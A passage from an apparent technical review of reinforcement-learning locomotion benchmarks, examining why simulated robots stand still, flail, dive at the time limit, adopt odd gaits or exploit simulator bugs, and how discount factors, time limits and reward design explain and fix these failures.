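The trap also depends on what the policy controls. Instead of setting torques directly, the policy in many animation and robotics projects chooses a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller computes the torque needed to move the joint towards it:

torque = −kₚ × (current angle − target angle) − k_d × joint velocity

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, with stiffness kₚ. The second acts like a brake, with strength k_d. People set both constants by hand.

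Reda and colleagues compared joint-angle targets with torques using TD3 on the PyBullet robots and found that policies that set joint-angle targets were more likely to get stuck standing. They explained that such a policy can stand and collect the survival bonus by outputting one constant set of angles. The controller holds the pose, so the policy doesn't need sensor readings. A policy that sets torques usually has to respond to every small sway, because a constant torque keeps pushing a joint even after it has reached the right angle.

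Walker2D was the hardest robot to get moving. The team first trained it for 180,000 steps from a wider range of starting poses, then returned to the standard pose once it had learned a basic gait. This worked, which supports their explanation, because a single set of target angles is unlikely to steady a robot that starts each episode in a different pose. For the robots in general, they also doubled the random noise added to actions during training, from 0.1 to 0.2.

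Policies that used joint-angle targets often learned faster at first, although some ended with lower returns, so the results don't show that these targets are worse overall. The team also pointed out that the benchmark's designers had tuned its rewards and starting poses for torques. The team ran each setting ten times but did not report how many runs ended with the policy standing still.

### Did DDPG stand still on Hopper?

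*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) makes a more specific claim about DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), the predecessor of TD3. Like TD3, DDPG trains a deterministic policy and explores by adding noise to its actions. The paper argues that on an unstable robot such as Hopper, this noise causes sudden falls, which make it hard for the algorithm to estimate future rewards. Surviving until the 1,000th step, for about 1,000 points, is then a local optimum. The paper says that DDPG on Hopper "does exactly this" and cites its learning curve as evidence.

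The paper's own figures don't establish the claim. Over five seeds, DDPG's mean return on Hopper was 1,632, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 607 to 2,370. A Hopper that stands still can't earn more than 1,000, so in at least one of the five runs it must have done something other than stand still.

Several quite different sets of runs would produce the same mean:

- Three runs stand still and earn 1,000 points each, while two hop forward and earn 2,580 each.
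- All five creep forward at 0.63 metres per second and never fall.
- All five move at 3 metres per second and fall after 408 steps.

The spread between runs helps a little to distinguish these possibilities. Henderson and colleagues report a standard error of 459 for the same setting, which implies that individual returns typically lay about 1,000 points from the mean. Five runs that behaved alike would not differ so much, so the second and third possibilities are unlikely. The first, in which some runs stood still while others hopped, is plausible because it would give a standard error of about 390. But a mixture of early falls and good hopping would fit just as well.

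When the team changed the type of unit or the layer sizes in the network that estimates future rewards, the average return for three of the variants fell to between 843 and 971, which is closer to 1,000. Their standard errors of 137 to 160 still imply that runs differed by roughly 300 points. If all five robots had stood until the time limit, each would have earned almost exactly 1,000. The noise in DDPG's actions might have toppled some of them early, but we can't tell that from an average return either.

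Two other implementations of DDPG averaged only 593 and 749 on Hopper with a comparable network. A Hopper that stays up for the whole episode earns at least about 1,000 unless it moves backwards, so many of these robots had probably fallen and would have scored higher by standing still.

Mania and colleagues list a DDPG score of about 1,100 on Hopper, which they estimated from another team's graph of five seeds. Standing still earns close to that, but this score is also an average, and slow hopping or a mixture of behaviours could produce it too.

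Henderson and colleagues' explanation may still be right for some of their runs, but their results show that the bonus alone doesn't trap every learner. On the same Hopper with the same bonus, PPO averaged 2,715 and TRPO, the algorithm from Schulman and colleagues' 2015 paper, averaged 2,965.

Distance travelled and episode length would have shown whether a policy was standing still, since a standing Hopper lasts 1,000 steps and goes almost nowhere. *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) did report distance for Hopper and Walker2D policies trained with OpenAI-ES, PPO, TD3 and SAC, with and without a reward for staying upright. A standing policy scores about zero on distance, whatever its bonus.

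### Stopping in front of obstacles

These experiments on the standard robots all date from 2022 or earlier, so they don't show how often the newest algorithms end up standing still. Survival bonuses are still in use. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots using human motion data, adds a constant reward at every step to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. Schulman and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2015.

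A similar trap appears in the harder task studied in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), where a legged robot learns to follow a commanded velocity over difficult ground. On stepping stones and balance beams, a policy trained from scratch tends to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. The reward includes a term for upright posture, which the robot can keep earning while standing still, much like a survival bonus.

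A common remedy for standing still is to reward the robot for getting closer to a goal, but the robot in *Light-Loco-Parkour* cannot measure how far it has travelled. *Light-Loco-Parkour* instead adds a reward for any forward speed within a band around the commanded speed. The robot can slow down to cross a beam and still earn this reward, but it does not earn it by standing in front of the beam.

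## The swimmer that flails in place, and what the discount factor has to do with it

Swimmer has no survival bonus and the robot cannot fall, so it earns nothing by staying still and cannot get trapped collecting a reward for standing. Learning algorithms still got stuck on this task for years. The first published explanation was the way the robot moves through fluid, but there is much stronger evidence for a later one, the discount factor.

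### The first diagnosis

In the paper where they discussed DDPG on Hopper, Henderson and colleagues also trained four algorithms on Swimmer, including ACKTR, a relative of TRPO. The last column of the table shows each mean return divided by the 25 points Swimmer earns per metre.

| Algorithm | Mean return | 95 per cent confidence interval | Approximate distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 214 | 141 to 287 | 8.6 m |
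| PPO | 107 | 101 to 118 | 4.3 m |
| ACKTR | 50 | 42 to 55 | 2.0 m |
| DDPG | 31 | 21 to 46 | 1.2 m |

In video replays, the team saw swimmers that curled up and flailed instead of swimming properly, with a return of about 130. They called this a local optimum and attributed it to the dynamics of the water-like environment. They warned that such a run's learning curve can look like successful training because the return rises. They asked researchers to show the trained policy in action as well as report its return.

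A swimmer that earns 130 points travels about 5 metres in 40 seconds, but the best published policies travel more than 14. The paper does not identify which algorithms produced the flailing. PPO is the most likely, since its interval is narrow and lies just below 130. TRPO's mean is well above 130, so at least some of its runs learned a better policy. ACKTR and DDPG mostly scored lower than a flailing swimmer would.

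### Three ways of moving

In *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*, Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a gap in the published scores. Reinforcement learning algorithms levelled off below 120, often at around 40, while direct policy search methods passed 300. These methods, which include evolutionary algorithms and the random search of Mania and colleagues, judge a policy only by its total score for an episode.

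The team plotted the swimmer's speed over all 1,000 steps for three representative behaviours. In the first, the swimmer throws its rear link (the tail) forward and ends up bent into a U. It gets an early burst of speed but soon stops. In the second, it also starts with a burst, then continues much more slowly. In the third, it undulates like a snake. It never moves as fast as the other two at the start, but it keeps going until the time limit.

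Franceschetti and colleagues then added up the discounted rewards for each behaviour. Throwing the tail forward and then staying stuck earned more than swimming like a snake at γ = 0.99, but less at γ = 0.99999. The team concluded that the algorithms had found the best behaviour for the objective they were given, and that this objective differed from the undiscounted return in the published tables.

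They also tested the remedy by setting γ to 0.9999 on the unmodified task. TRPO, TD3, SAC and TQC (a later relative of SAC) all achieved returns above 300, although two of the four were somewhat unstable. Changing γ would not have solved the problem if the fluid alone had caused it.

### A worked example

These speeds are invented for illustration. One swimmer moves at 1.5 metres per second for 30 steps and then stops. A second starts the same way but then flails along at 0.09 metres per second, which gives it a return close to the 130 that Henderson and colleagues reported. A third swims at a steady 0.36 metres per second. The table gives each swimmer's total reward over 1,000 steps, ignoring the tiny control cost.

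| Discount factor | Burst, then nothing | Burst, then flailing | Steady stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 39 | 46 | 36 |
| 0.995 | 42 | 57 | 72 |
| 0.999 | 44 | 99 | 228 |
| 0.9999 | 45 | 128 | 343 |
| 1 (undiscounted) | 45 | 132 | 360 |

At γ = 0.99, the steady stroke ranks last, although its undiscounted return is eight times that of the burst alone. The burst's value hardly depends on γ because the burst ends within 1.2 seconds. The steady stroke earns most of its reward later, when a discount factor of 0.99 makes it count for much less.

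In this example, the steady stroke starts to outscore the burst alone at γ = 0.991 and the burst with flailing at about 0.993. Real algorithms seem to need a higher γ, probably because they have to improve a clumsy stroke before they have a good one. A clumsy stroke of 0.1 metres per second is worth only 10 discounted points at γ = 0.99, and it doesn't outscore the burst alone until γ reaches about 0.998. Below that value, an algorithm that has already found the burst would have to score lower for a while to learn to swim.

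### Is the burst really the best policy at γ = 0.99?

Franceschetti and colleagues conclude slightly more than their evidence supports, since they compared only three behaviours. A swimmer that burst forward and then swam steadily would collect about 66 discounted points in the example, far more than any of the three. The burst alone can be optimal only if the swimmer can't follow it with a proper stroke.

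According to Franceschetti and colleagues, the swimmer cannot generate more speed from its U shape. They do not explain why, but part of the reason may be that straightening out earns negative rewards, since bending moved the neck forward and unbending may move it back. If the swimmer lost as much by unbending as it had earned in the burst, then at γ = 0.99 it would lose 39 discounted points to reach a stroke that was then worth only 27, so it would do better to stay bent. At γ = 0.999, it would lose 44 points to reach a stroke worth about 217.

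Whether the flailing swimmer is in a local optimum therefore depends on whether the return is discounted. Henderson and colleagues' description may be accurate for the undiscounted return, which they reported. It is misleading for the discounted return, which the algorithms were trained on, because flailing can score higher there than a proper swimming stroke. In that case, switching to the stroke would lower the discounted return, so exploring more widely or training for longer should not lead an algorithm to switch. Their warning about learning curves holds under either explanation.

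### Measuring speed at the head

The burst also depends on where the software measures speed. Swimmer's reward uses the speed of the neck, which is easier to calculate than the speed of the body's centre of mass. Throwing the tail forward gives the neck a sudden push, so the reward is high even though the body as a whole travels much less.

The swimmer can earn this kind of reward only once by changing shape. Its neck can't get further from the centre of mass than the length of its body allows, so it has to travel to earn more. Over 1,000 steps, the bonus from bending is small compared with the 360 points for swimming, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 the two are about equal.

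Franceschetti and colleagues describe a second fix, which another team had used in 2019. It measures speed at the head instead of the neck. Throwing the tail forward has little effect on the head's speed, so the early burst no longer earns much reward. A good swimmer's return over a full episode hardly changes, because the head and neck are at opposite ends of the same link and travel almost the same distance over 14 metres.

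Moving the sensor makes the task different from the one in older papers, whereas raising γ changes only the training. But moving the sensor lets γ stay at 0.99, which is useful if the algorithm becomes unstable at higher values.

An earlier comment from SAC's developers hinted that the reward was at fault. They had tested SAC on a version of Swimmer from another software library, and they told Mania and colleagues that the OpenAI version was harder for SAC because of its reward function.

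### Random search and the claims for evolution

Random search compares undiscounted totals for whole episodes, so in the example it would compare 45 with 360. Mania and colleagues report an average best return of 361 after a million steps, against about 110 for PPO and 120 for TRPO. They read the PPO and TRPO figures off another team's graphs. One version of their search reached 325 in 100 episodes.

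Results like these made Swimmer a popular task for papers that compare evolutionary methods with reinforcement learning or combine the two. Franceschetti and colleagues list nine such papers, along with three on reinforcement learning alone, and say that readers should disregard these papers' reinforcement learning results on Swimmer. In the comparisons, the evolutionary methods optimized the undiscounted sum of rewards, which the papers reported, while the reinforcement learning methods optimized a discounted sum. A method that combines the two could also look good on Swimmer only because its evolutionary part counts late rewards in full.

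The criticism is sound, but Franceschetti and colleagues did not repeat the twelve papers' experiments with a higher γ, so we don't know how many of the rankings would change. Evolutionary methods may keep a small lead, since the best score the team found in the literature was 362, from random search. They also have the real advantage of having no discount factor that someone can set wrongly. But the old results don't support the broader claim that evolutionary methods are better at discovering how to swim.

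Some of the scores that Mania and colleagues collected do not fit a simple division between the two families. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples policies and keeps the best, also judges whole episodes, yet it scored about zero on Swimmer in their table. Franceschetti and colleagues, however, say that it easily passes 300. Counting every reward in full is apparently not enough if the search goes badly. By contrast, a reinforcement learning method called natural policy gradient reached 325 with simple policies in about 1,500 episodes, while TRPO, a closely related method that used a neural network, never reached that score.

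They also compared how many steps each method needed to reach a return of 128.25, a threshold from an earlier paper on evolution strategies. Random search needed 60,000 steps, evolution strategies 1.39 million and TRPO 4.59 million. But Henderson and colleagues' curled-up swimmers earned about 130, so a method could reach this threshold without learning to swim.

### Newer tests of the discount factor

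Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, trained SAC with several discount factors on all six robots, with ten seeds for each setting. Swimmer needed γ = 0.999, but the usual 0.99 gave the highest returns on the other five.

The problem also occurs in version 5 of the tasks. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, ran SAC on the new Swimmer with 30 seeds per setting. SAC scored poorly at γ = 0.99. It could solve the task after careful tuning, but the result was "quite sensitive to the choice of γ", so choosing a large value is not a dependable fix. The team called the discounted objective "a crutch" for researchers who really care about long-term average performance.

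Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, removed the time limit, so that Swimmer ran for 3 million steps without being reset to its starting pose. They measured each trained policy's margin over random actions. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 made this margin about eight times as large for both TD3 and SAC. PPO's margin rose by 68 per cent, but DDPG's fell by 89 per cent. The improvements started from a low base, because none of the algorithms learned to swim reasonably well in most runs.

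The same experiment revealed a separate cause of failure. Nothing limits the angle of Swimmer's front link, so a swimmer that keeps turning the same way produces ever larger readings. In one TD3 run, the angle drifted from 0 to −50 radians, or about eight full turns, within the first million steps, so the policy kept receiving new readings. When Wan and colleagues made the angles reset after each full turn, the gain over random actions became about 17 times as large for DDPG, 11 times for SAC and 4.5 times for TD3.

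This conversion doesn't change the physics or the reward, so discounting cannot explain everything that goes wrong on Swimmer. It probably matters less in the standard benchmark, where the swimmer returns to its starting pose every 1,000 steps and has less time to turn.

### Why not always use a higher discount factor?

Outside Swimmer, a discount factor of 0.999 usually gave worse results than 0.99. Wan and colleagues tested four algorithms on 14 other tasks, and the average result was worse at the higher value in 52 of the 56 combinations, though some of the differences were small. Among the robots that returned to the start after a fall, Humanoid lost the most, between 42 and 75 per cent of its gain over random actions.

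A higher discount factor can hurt learning partly because it enlarges errors in the value estimates. If a policy earns an average of r points a step, the estimated value of every state includes a common part of about r/(1 − γ). For a Humanoid that earns 8 points a step, this part is 800 at γ = 0.99 and 8,000 at γ = 0.999. The algorithm chooses between two actions by comparing their values, which may differ by only a few points. A 1 per cent error in the common part, which is 8 points at γ = 0.99 and 80 at γ = 0.999, can hide that difference.

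Wan and colleagues tested this idea by adding 100 points to every reward. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change which policy is best, but it adds 10,000 to every value at γ = 0.99. HalfCheetah's gain over random actions fell by 55 to 96 per cent, depending on the algorithm. Swimmer may tolerate a high γ better than most robots because it earns so little. At 0.36 points a step, the part common to all its values is 36 at γ = 0.99 and only 360 at 0.999.

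Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AdaGamma* that when researchers care about the undiscounted return, a γ below 1 is best seen as a way to make value estimates more reliable, though it adds some bias. Their method trains a small network to set γ between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. On Humanoid, it raised SAC's average return from 5,371 to 6,908.

Raising γ has another drawback for robots with a survival bonus. It makes Swimmer's early burst less attractive because later rewards count for more, but for the same reason it makes standing still more attractive, since most of the survival bonus arrives later. Raising γ to 0.999 helps Swimmer learn to swim, but by the earlier break-even formula, a Humanoid moving at 1 metre per second would have to stay up for about 1,600 steps instead of 160 before moving earned more than standing, and an episode lasts only 1,000 steps.

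This can't explain every drop at 0.999. HalfCheetah has no survival bonus, yet SAC did worse on it too in Hisaki and Ono's tests. Large value estimates are the more likely cause there.

### Learning from the average reward

Another approach is to drop the discount factor and maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited time. In the worked example, the steady stroke averages 0.36 points a step, while the burst that leads to nothing averages zero in the long run. To keep the value estimates finite, the algorithm subtracts the average reward from each reward before adding them up:

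(r₀ − average) + (r₁ − average) + (r₂ − average) + …

This also removes the large common part that causes trouble at high γ. Hisaki and Ono built a version of SAC on this principle. On every robot except HalfCheetah, it did at least as well as SAC with the best discount factor for that robot. On Swimmer, it matched SAC at γ = 0.999 with no discount factor to tune. Adamczyk and colleagues developed a similar algorithm that also did well on Swimmer, with 20 seeds, but Swimmer and Humanoid still needed a different setting from the other robots for how strongly the algorithm favours random actions.

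Wan and colleagues tested a compromise called reward centring, which keeps γ but subtracts an estimate of the average reward from each reward. On their Swimmer without resets, SAC's gain over random actions became about 24 times as large, again from a low base, and TD3's nearly doubled. Long-term performance still declined as γ approached 1, but much less sharply than without centring.

Average-reward methods suit Swimmer because it never falls. When a robot does fall, the researcher must return it to the start and decide how many points to deduct. An earlier average-reward method fixed this penalty at 100 points. When Hisaki and Ono tried penalties of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on Ant, 10 worked best. Their own method adjusts the penalty during training, but the researcher still has to choose how often the robot may fall.

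## Dives at the end of an episode and odd gaits that score well

A Hopper that falls on step 1,000 loses at most 1 point compared with one that lands safely, because the episode ends there either way. The reward doesn't depend on what would happen after the last step, and it barely depends on how the body moves, as long as it moves forward. A robot can therefore score well with behaviour that few people would call good walking.

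### Falling at the right moment

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the gain from a late fall with a two-state game, the Last Moment problem. The player starts in state A. On each step it can stay there for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. State B has no exit, and the player loses 1 point for every step spent there. The game ends after a fixed number of steps, T.

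If T is 10, a player that jumps at once earns 1 point and then loses 9, for a return of −8. A player that waits and jumps on the tenth step earns 1 point, the best possible return, because the game ends before the trap takes away any points. Only a player that knows how much time remains can do this reliably. State A looks the same on every step, so a player without a clock has to treat the first step like the last. If the game lasts three steps or more, that player's best policy is never to jump.

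In the standard Hopper task, the policy's inputs don't include the time, so Pardo and colleagues added the time remaining. They trained PPO with and without this input on 19 simulated control tasks, using the same ten seeds. On Hopper with 300-step episodes, the policy with the added input hopped efficiently and then threw itself forward just before the time limit, which they call a "photo finish".

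The gain from a dive is small, and the timing has to be precise. Suppose a Hopper earns 3 points a step, and its dive carries it 20 centimetres further than hopping would have in the same time. The dive is worth 25 points. If the Hopper falls 8 steps (about 0.06 seconds) too early, it loses 24 points, which is nearly all of the gain.

The clock also made learning more stable, because the value of a posture depends on how much time remains. For a Hopper that earns 3 points a step with γ = 1, that value falls steadily from 3,000 at the start of a 1,000-step episode to zero at the end. At γ = 0.99, it changes little until the last few hundred steps. Without a clock, the algorithm has to average the different values that the same posture has at different times.

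The results fit this explanation. At γ = 0.99, PPO without a clock often matched PPO with a clock at first, then levelled off as the robots improved and reached the time limit more often, for example on Walker2d and Humanoid. At γ = 1, its performance often collapsed, and on Hopper it could learn to stay in place and collect the survival bonus. The conflicting values probably caused much of the collapse. The undiscounted bonus also makes standing more attractive, but PPO with a clock received the same bonus and still learned to move.

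The time remaining can also change how much risk is worth taking. In another of the team's examples, a driver in a queue of cars must reach an exit nine places ahead before time runs out. Staying in the queue is safe and moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking works 80 per cent of the time but carries a 10 per cent risk of a collision, which ends the episode. A driver who always overtakes reaches the exit only about a third of the time, so overtaking is worth the risk only when time is short. With the remaining time as an input, PPO learned to switch between the two. Without that input, it learned a fixed mixture that varied from seed to seed.

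Mania and colleagues point out that a Humanoid could score above the 5,000 points for standing still by diving forward at the very end of the episode. If the body topples stiffly about its feet, the torso moves forward about 1 metre as it drops from a height of 1.4 metres to the 1-metre limit, which adds about 80 points at most. Mania and colleagues were making a point about the reward and did not report seeing such a dive. A policy without a clock couldn't time one, although a Humanoid that loses its balance very slowly might happen to fall near the end.

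A fall can earn a much higher score if the algorithm designs the body as well as the policy. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve virtual creatures in simulation. In 1994, one of these researchers, Karl Sims, scored creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snakelike movement, but the winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to get further. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed. The benchmark robots have fixed bodies, so their height limits what they can gain by toppling.

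### Learning to hop past the time limit

A Hopper that dives at step 300 is no use if the goal is to keep hopping. Pardo and colleagues therefore update the value estimate differently for tasks that really end at the time limit and tasks in which the limit only resets the training episode. If the task really ends, the estimate takes the remaining time into account, and the algorithm adds no future reward after the last step. If the robot should carry on indefinitely, the algorithm still adds the discounted value of the next state at the time limit, and leaves it out only after a fall.

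Pardo and colleagues call the rule for indefinite tasks *partial-episode bootstrapping*. Bootstrapping means using one estimate to correct another, and here it continues past the point where the episode was cut short.

They showed the effect on a small grid with a 50-point goal in one corner and a 20-point goal in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1 point and each episode lasts at most three steps. With a clock, the program learned to go to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise to stay put. With partial-episode bootstrapping, it learned to head for the 50-point goal from anywhere, which is the best policy if time is unlimited. The standard method, which has no clock and treats the limit as a real ending, learned to head for the nearest goal even when it could not arrive in time, which is the wrong policy whether time is limited or unlimited.

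The team then trained PPO on Hopper and Walker2d in 300-step episodes and tested the policies for up to a million steps. The new rule clearly outperformed standard PPO, even when standard PPO trained on 1,000-step episodes. A Hopper trained only on 200-step episodes, which last 1.6 seconds, hopped for at least a million steps, or more than two hours.

This is possible because hopping is repetitive. Once a Hopper has a steady rhythm, its posture at step 100,000 is much like its posture at step 150, which the policy has already practised. Pardo and colleagues warn that the rule depends on reliable value estimates at the cut-off. If short episodes from a fixed start never reach some important states, researchers need to vary the starting states. Reda and colleagues later found gains with TD3 from the same correction.

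The standard benchmark falls between the two types of task. Papers report the return over 1,000 steps, as if the task ended there, but a reader told that a robot has learned to run will assume it could keep running. A well-timed dive scores slightly higher than a safe landing under the published measure.

### The humanoid that lunges at its goal

The problem that arises with time limits also arises when a robot has to reach a place and the objective doesn't depend on what it does on arrival. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to reach a target position as soon as possible. The "survival" in the title refers to survival analysis, the statistics of how long an event takes to happen, not to a survival bonus.

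The success rate was the share of episodes in which the humanoid reached the target at least once. It was below 40 per cent with a network of 4 layers and 100 per cent with 32 layers. But with every size of network, the humanoid spent a negligible number of steps out of 1,000 at the target. It lunged at the target at full speed and collapsed when it got there.

The remedy was to count the target as reached only after the robot had stayed there for k consecutive steps. With k = 32 and the 32-layer network, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps at the target. A falling robot can touch the target briefly, but staying for 32 steps requires some balance. Small values of k didn't help. In tests with 16-layer networks, a humanoid that had met the requirement was still almost certain to be outside the target area at some later step when k was 8 or less.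 At k = 32, the probability at the worst step was about 43 per cent.

An Ant trained with the original objective also arrived too fast. It overshot slightly, but its four legs let it recover and turn back. It still spent more than 800 steps at the target, so the same omission did little harm. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a target did much worse. It hit the cube so hard that the cube passed through the target area and kept going. The success rate was about 90 per cent, but the cube spent almost no time at the target.

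### Many gaits, one score

In their test with 100 seeds, Mania and colleagues found Humanoid policies that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. All of them came from the same algorithm, settings and reward. The odd gaits appeared on the seeds that trained more slowly, and a study with three seeds could easily have missed them. Mania and colleagues did not count these gaits or give their returns.

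Odd gaits can score well because the reward for covering a distance is the same however the robot moves. A Humanoid that walks backwards gets as much reward per metre as one that walks forwards, if its back faces the rewarded direction. The limits on torso height rule out crawling but not hopping or spinning.

Humanoid's control cost is too small to favour a relaxed gait by much. Ignoring contact costs, a gait that applies maximum torque at every joint scores higher than an effortless one if it is a quarter of a metre per second faster.

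Wang, Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations*, turned this gap to their advantage. They built a detailed model of a sprinter with 136 muscle-tendon units and trained it with one reward formula for every task: speed along the track, plus a fixed reward for not ending the episode, minus a penalty for forcing joints past their limits. Only the rules for ending an episode told the gaits apart:

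| Task | The episode also ends if |
|---|---|
| 100-metre dash | no extra rule |
| Backpedalling | the pelvis turns more than 15° from facing backwards |
| Side-shuffling | the pelvis turns more than 30° from facing sideways |
| One-legged hopping | the left foot touches the ground |

All four tasks also end if the sprinter falls or leaves its lane. The same reward for speed produced four different gaits, so rewarding speed alone doesn't determine the gait.

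The sprinter also shows that a simple reward can produce a natural gait. Without an extra rule or recordings of people to copy, it learned to land on its toes and lift its knees high, and its motion closely matched measurements of real sprinters. Human muscles and joints limit which movements are fast, so a realistic body rules out some odd gaits that the reward alone would allow. The benchmark's Humanoid has simple motors at its joints and no muscles.

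Reda and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Farzad Abdolhosseini multiplied the robots' motor torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6 and trained the robots with PPO. Stronger motors led to higher returns. With weaker ones, the robots got stuck more often, and below some level they could not walk at all. But Reda and colleagues warn that high torque limits tend to produce unnatural movement, so a change that raises the return can make the gait worse.

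Recent humanoids have the same problem even with more elaborate rewards. *FastTD3* (2025), which introduced a faster version of TD3, trained a simulated Unitree G1 with a reward function that already produced a natural walk under PPO. With FastTD3, the robot made abrupt arm movements that ruled out using the policy on real hardware. Stronger penalties gave a smoother gait, but with those penalties PPO trained slowly and produced a robot that walked too slowly. A reward that seems to describe good walking may produce it only with the algorithm used to tune that reward.

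*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) compared two methods on a humanoid with 56 controllable joints. One was TD-MPC2, which plans using a learned model of the robot and its surroundings. The other, Puppeteer, uses the same algorithm but first learns to imitate 836 recordings of human movement. The two earned similar returns, but 46 people who compared pairs of clips broadly preferred Puppeteer's movements.

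### HalfCheetah on its back

HalfCheetah has even fewer restrictions than Humanoid, because its episodes continue whatever its posture. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, shows a video of one that had learned to move forward while lying on its back. Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, offered a "best guess" at how this happened:

1. Random movements showed that falling forward earned more than standing still.
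2. The policy came to fall forward every time.
3. After a fall, a single burst of force flipped the robot over and earned a little more.
4. The flip became a habit too.
5. From then on, learning to move while upside down was easier than learning to get up and run.

Sliding along on its back can be a local optimum for a robot. Suppose it slides at 2 metres per second and earns 2 points a step. Getting up takes 20 steps, during which it earns nothing, and it must then run upright, which it has never practised. Until it can run faster than 2 metres per second, every attempt to get up lowers its return.

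A HalfCheetah may also end up on its back because it runs too fast. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) reports that the robot tends to turn upside down as its speed increases. *GEP-PG* (2018) found that a cheetah that runs too fast may fall, so performance drops suddenly close to the best policy. Irpan describes a robot that never learned to run, but these reports suggest that a good runner can also tip over. It can then continue from that position because no termination rule ends the episode.

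Irpan reserves the term "reward hacking" for a clever solution that earns more than the one the designer intended, and thinks poor local optima are much more common. By that definition, the upside-down run is reward hacking only if it earned more than running upright would have. It probably didn't, but the essay gives no return for the run. High scores on HalfCheetah don't resolve the question either, because they show how far the robot travelled but not which way up it was.

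### Speed from faults in the simulator

Some movements score well only because the simulated physics is wrong. In the collection by Lehman and colleagues, Sims describes swimming creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly. His simulator used a crude method to calculate motion from one moment to the next, and its errors grew with speed. When the creatures twitched, these errors added energy to the simulation, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. When Sims scored creatures on jumping, some knocked two corners of their own bodies together and triggered a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air.

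A later team, led by Nick Cheney, evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, the lowest of which sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team fixed this by requiring larger bodies, increasing the damping on contact with the ground and changing how the simulator chose its time step.

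These faults still occur. The University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes a student project in which an evolutionary algorithm's score rose and then levelled off, as it would in a successful run. The supervisor asked for a video of the best robot and found that it was using a physics bug to fly away.

Most of these accounts come from evolutionary experiments in which the body could change as well as the controller, so they are weak evidence of how often policies exploit MuJoCo. But reinforcement learning with a fixed body can find such faults too. Wang and colleagues trained a sprinter with a contact point under each heel, inherited from an earlier model designed for a narrow range of sprinting motions. These points provided unrealistic leverage and friction, which policies exploited by striking the ground with the heel. The team then raised the points and reduced their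 friction, which made heel strikes less advantageous. The mistake was in the model of the foot, and the physics engine was working correctly.

A faulty heel is harder to notice than a flying robot. It makes the runner somewhat faster, and the result still looks like running.

### Three different faults

A strange gait on video can have several causes. One way to find the cause is to compare the policy with one that moves as the designers intended, first on the training objective and then on the score the paper reports.

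| Fault | Higher on the training objective | Higher on the reported score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck learner | Intended policy | Intended policy | Humanoid that stands still under random search |
| Mismatched objective | Strange policy | Intended policy | Swimmer that flails at γ = 0.99 |
| Incomplete reward | Strange policy, or a tie | Strange policy, or a tie | Robot that flies by exploiting a physics bug |

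A learner stuck in a local optimum has missed a policy that would score higher on its own objective. Training with another seed or searching more widely may find that policy. Irpan's upside-down HalfCheetah is also an example if running upright would have earned more.

When the objective doesn't match the intended behavior, the algorithm may still have optimized it perfectly. A better algorithm would find the same policy, so the researcher has to change the objective, for example by raising γ for Swimmer.

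When the reward is incomplete, the strange behaviour raises the reported score, or at least doesn't lower it. Hopper's dive at the end of an episode is an example if the designers wanted a robot that could keep hopping. A better algorithm or discount factor won't fix this, because neither the objective nor the score includes the missing requirement.

The diagnosis can depend on which score a paper reports. The lunging humanoid has an incomplete reward if the paper reports only the success rate, which was 100 per cent, but a mismatched objective if it reports time at the target. Larger networks raised the success rate to its maximum and left the time at the target close to zero, so the problem was not a stuck learner.

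A learner can be stuck in a local optimum while its reward is also incomplete. Mania and colleagues found their odd Humanoid gaits on slow seeds, which suggests that these learners were stuck and that a normal running gait would have scored higher. The reward was also incomplete, because a Humanoid hopping on one leg would have received just as much as one running at the same speed. To separate the two faults, researchers would need the return for each gait and a good two-legged policy for comparison. Such policies are easy to obtain for the standard Humanoid but may not exist yet for a new robot.

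## How these behaviours pass for progress on a learning curve

When a Hopper learns only to keep its balance, its learning curve can climb steeply and then level off, much like the curve of a Hopper that learns to hop. The two can look alike because the return adds the survival bonus to the forward reward, and the graph shows only the total.

### A Hopper that learns only to balance

An untrained Hopper earns about 20 points. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) reports a return of 18.3 for one that acts at random. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings of random Hoppers whose episodes lasted 22 steps on average and returned about 19 points. At 1 point a step, the survival bonus contributed 22 points and the forward reward about −3, so at the start of training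 the return mostly measures how long the robot takes to fall over.

The next table follows a Hopper that never learns to hop. The first row comes from those recordings and the others are invented.

| Training steps | Average return | Average episode length | From the survival bonus | From forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 22 | 22 | −3 |
| 100,000 | 108 | 95 | 95 | 13 |
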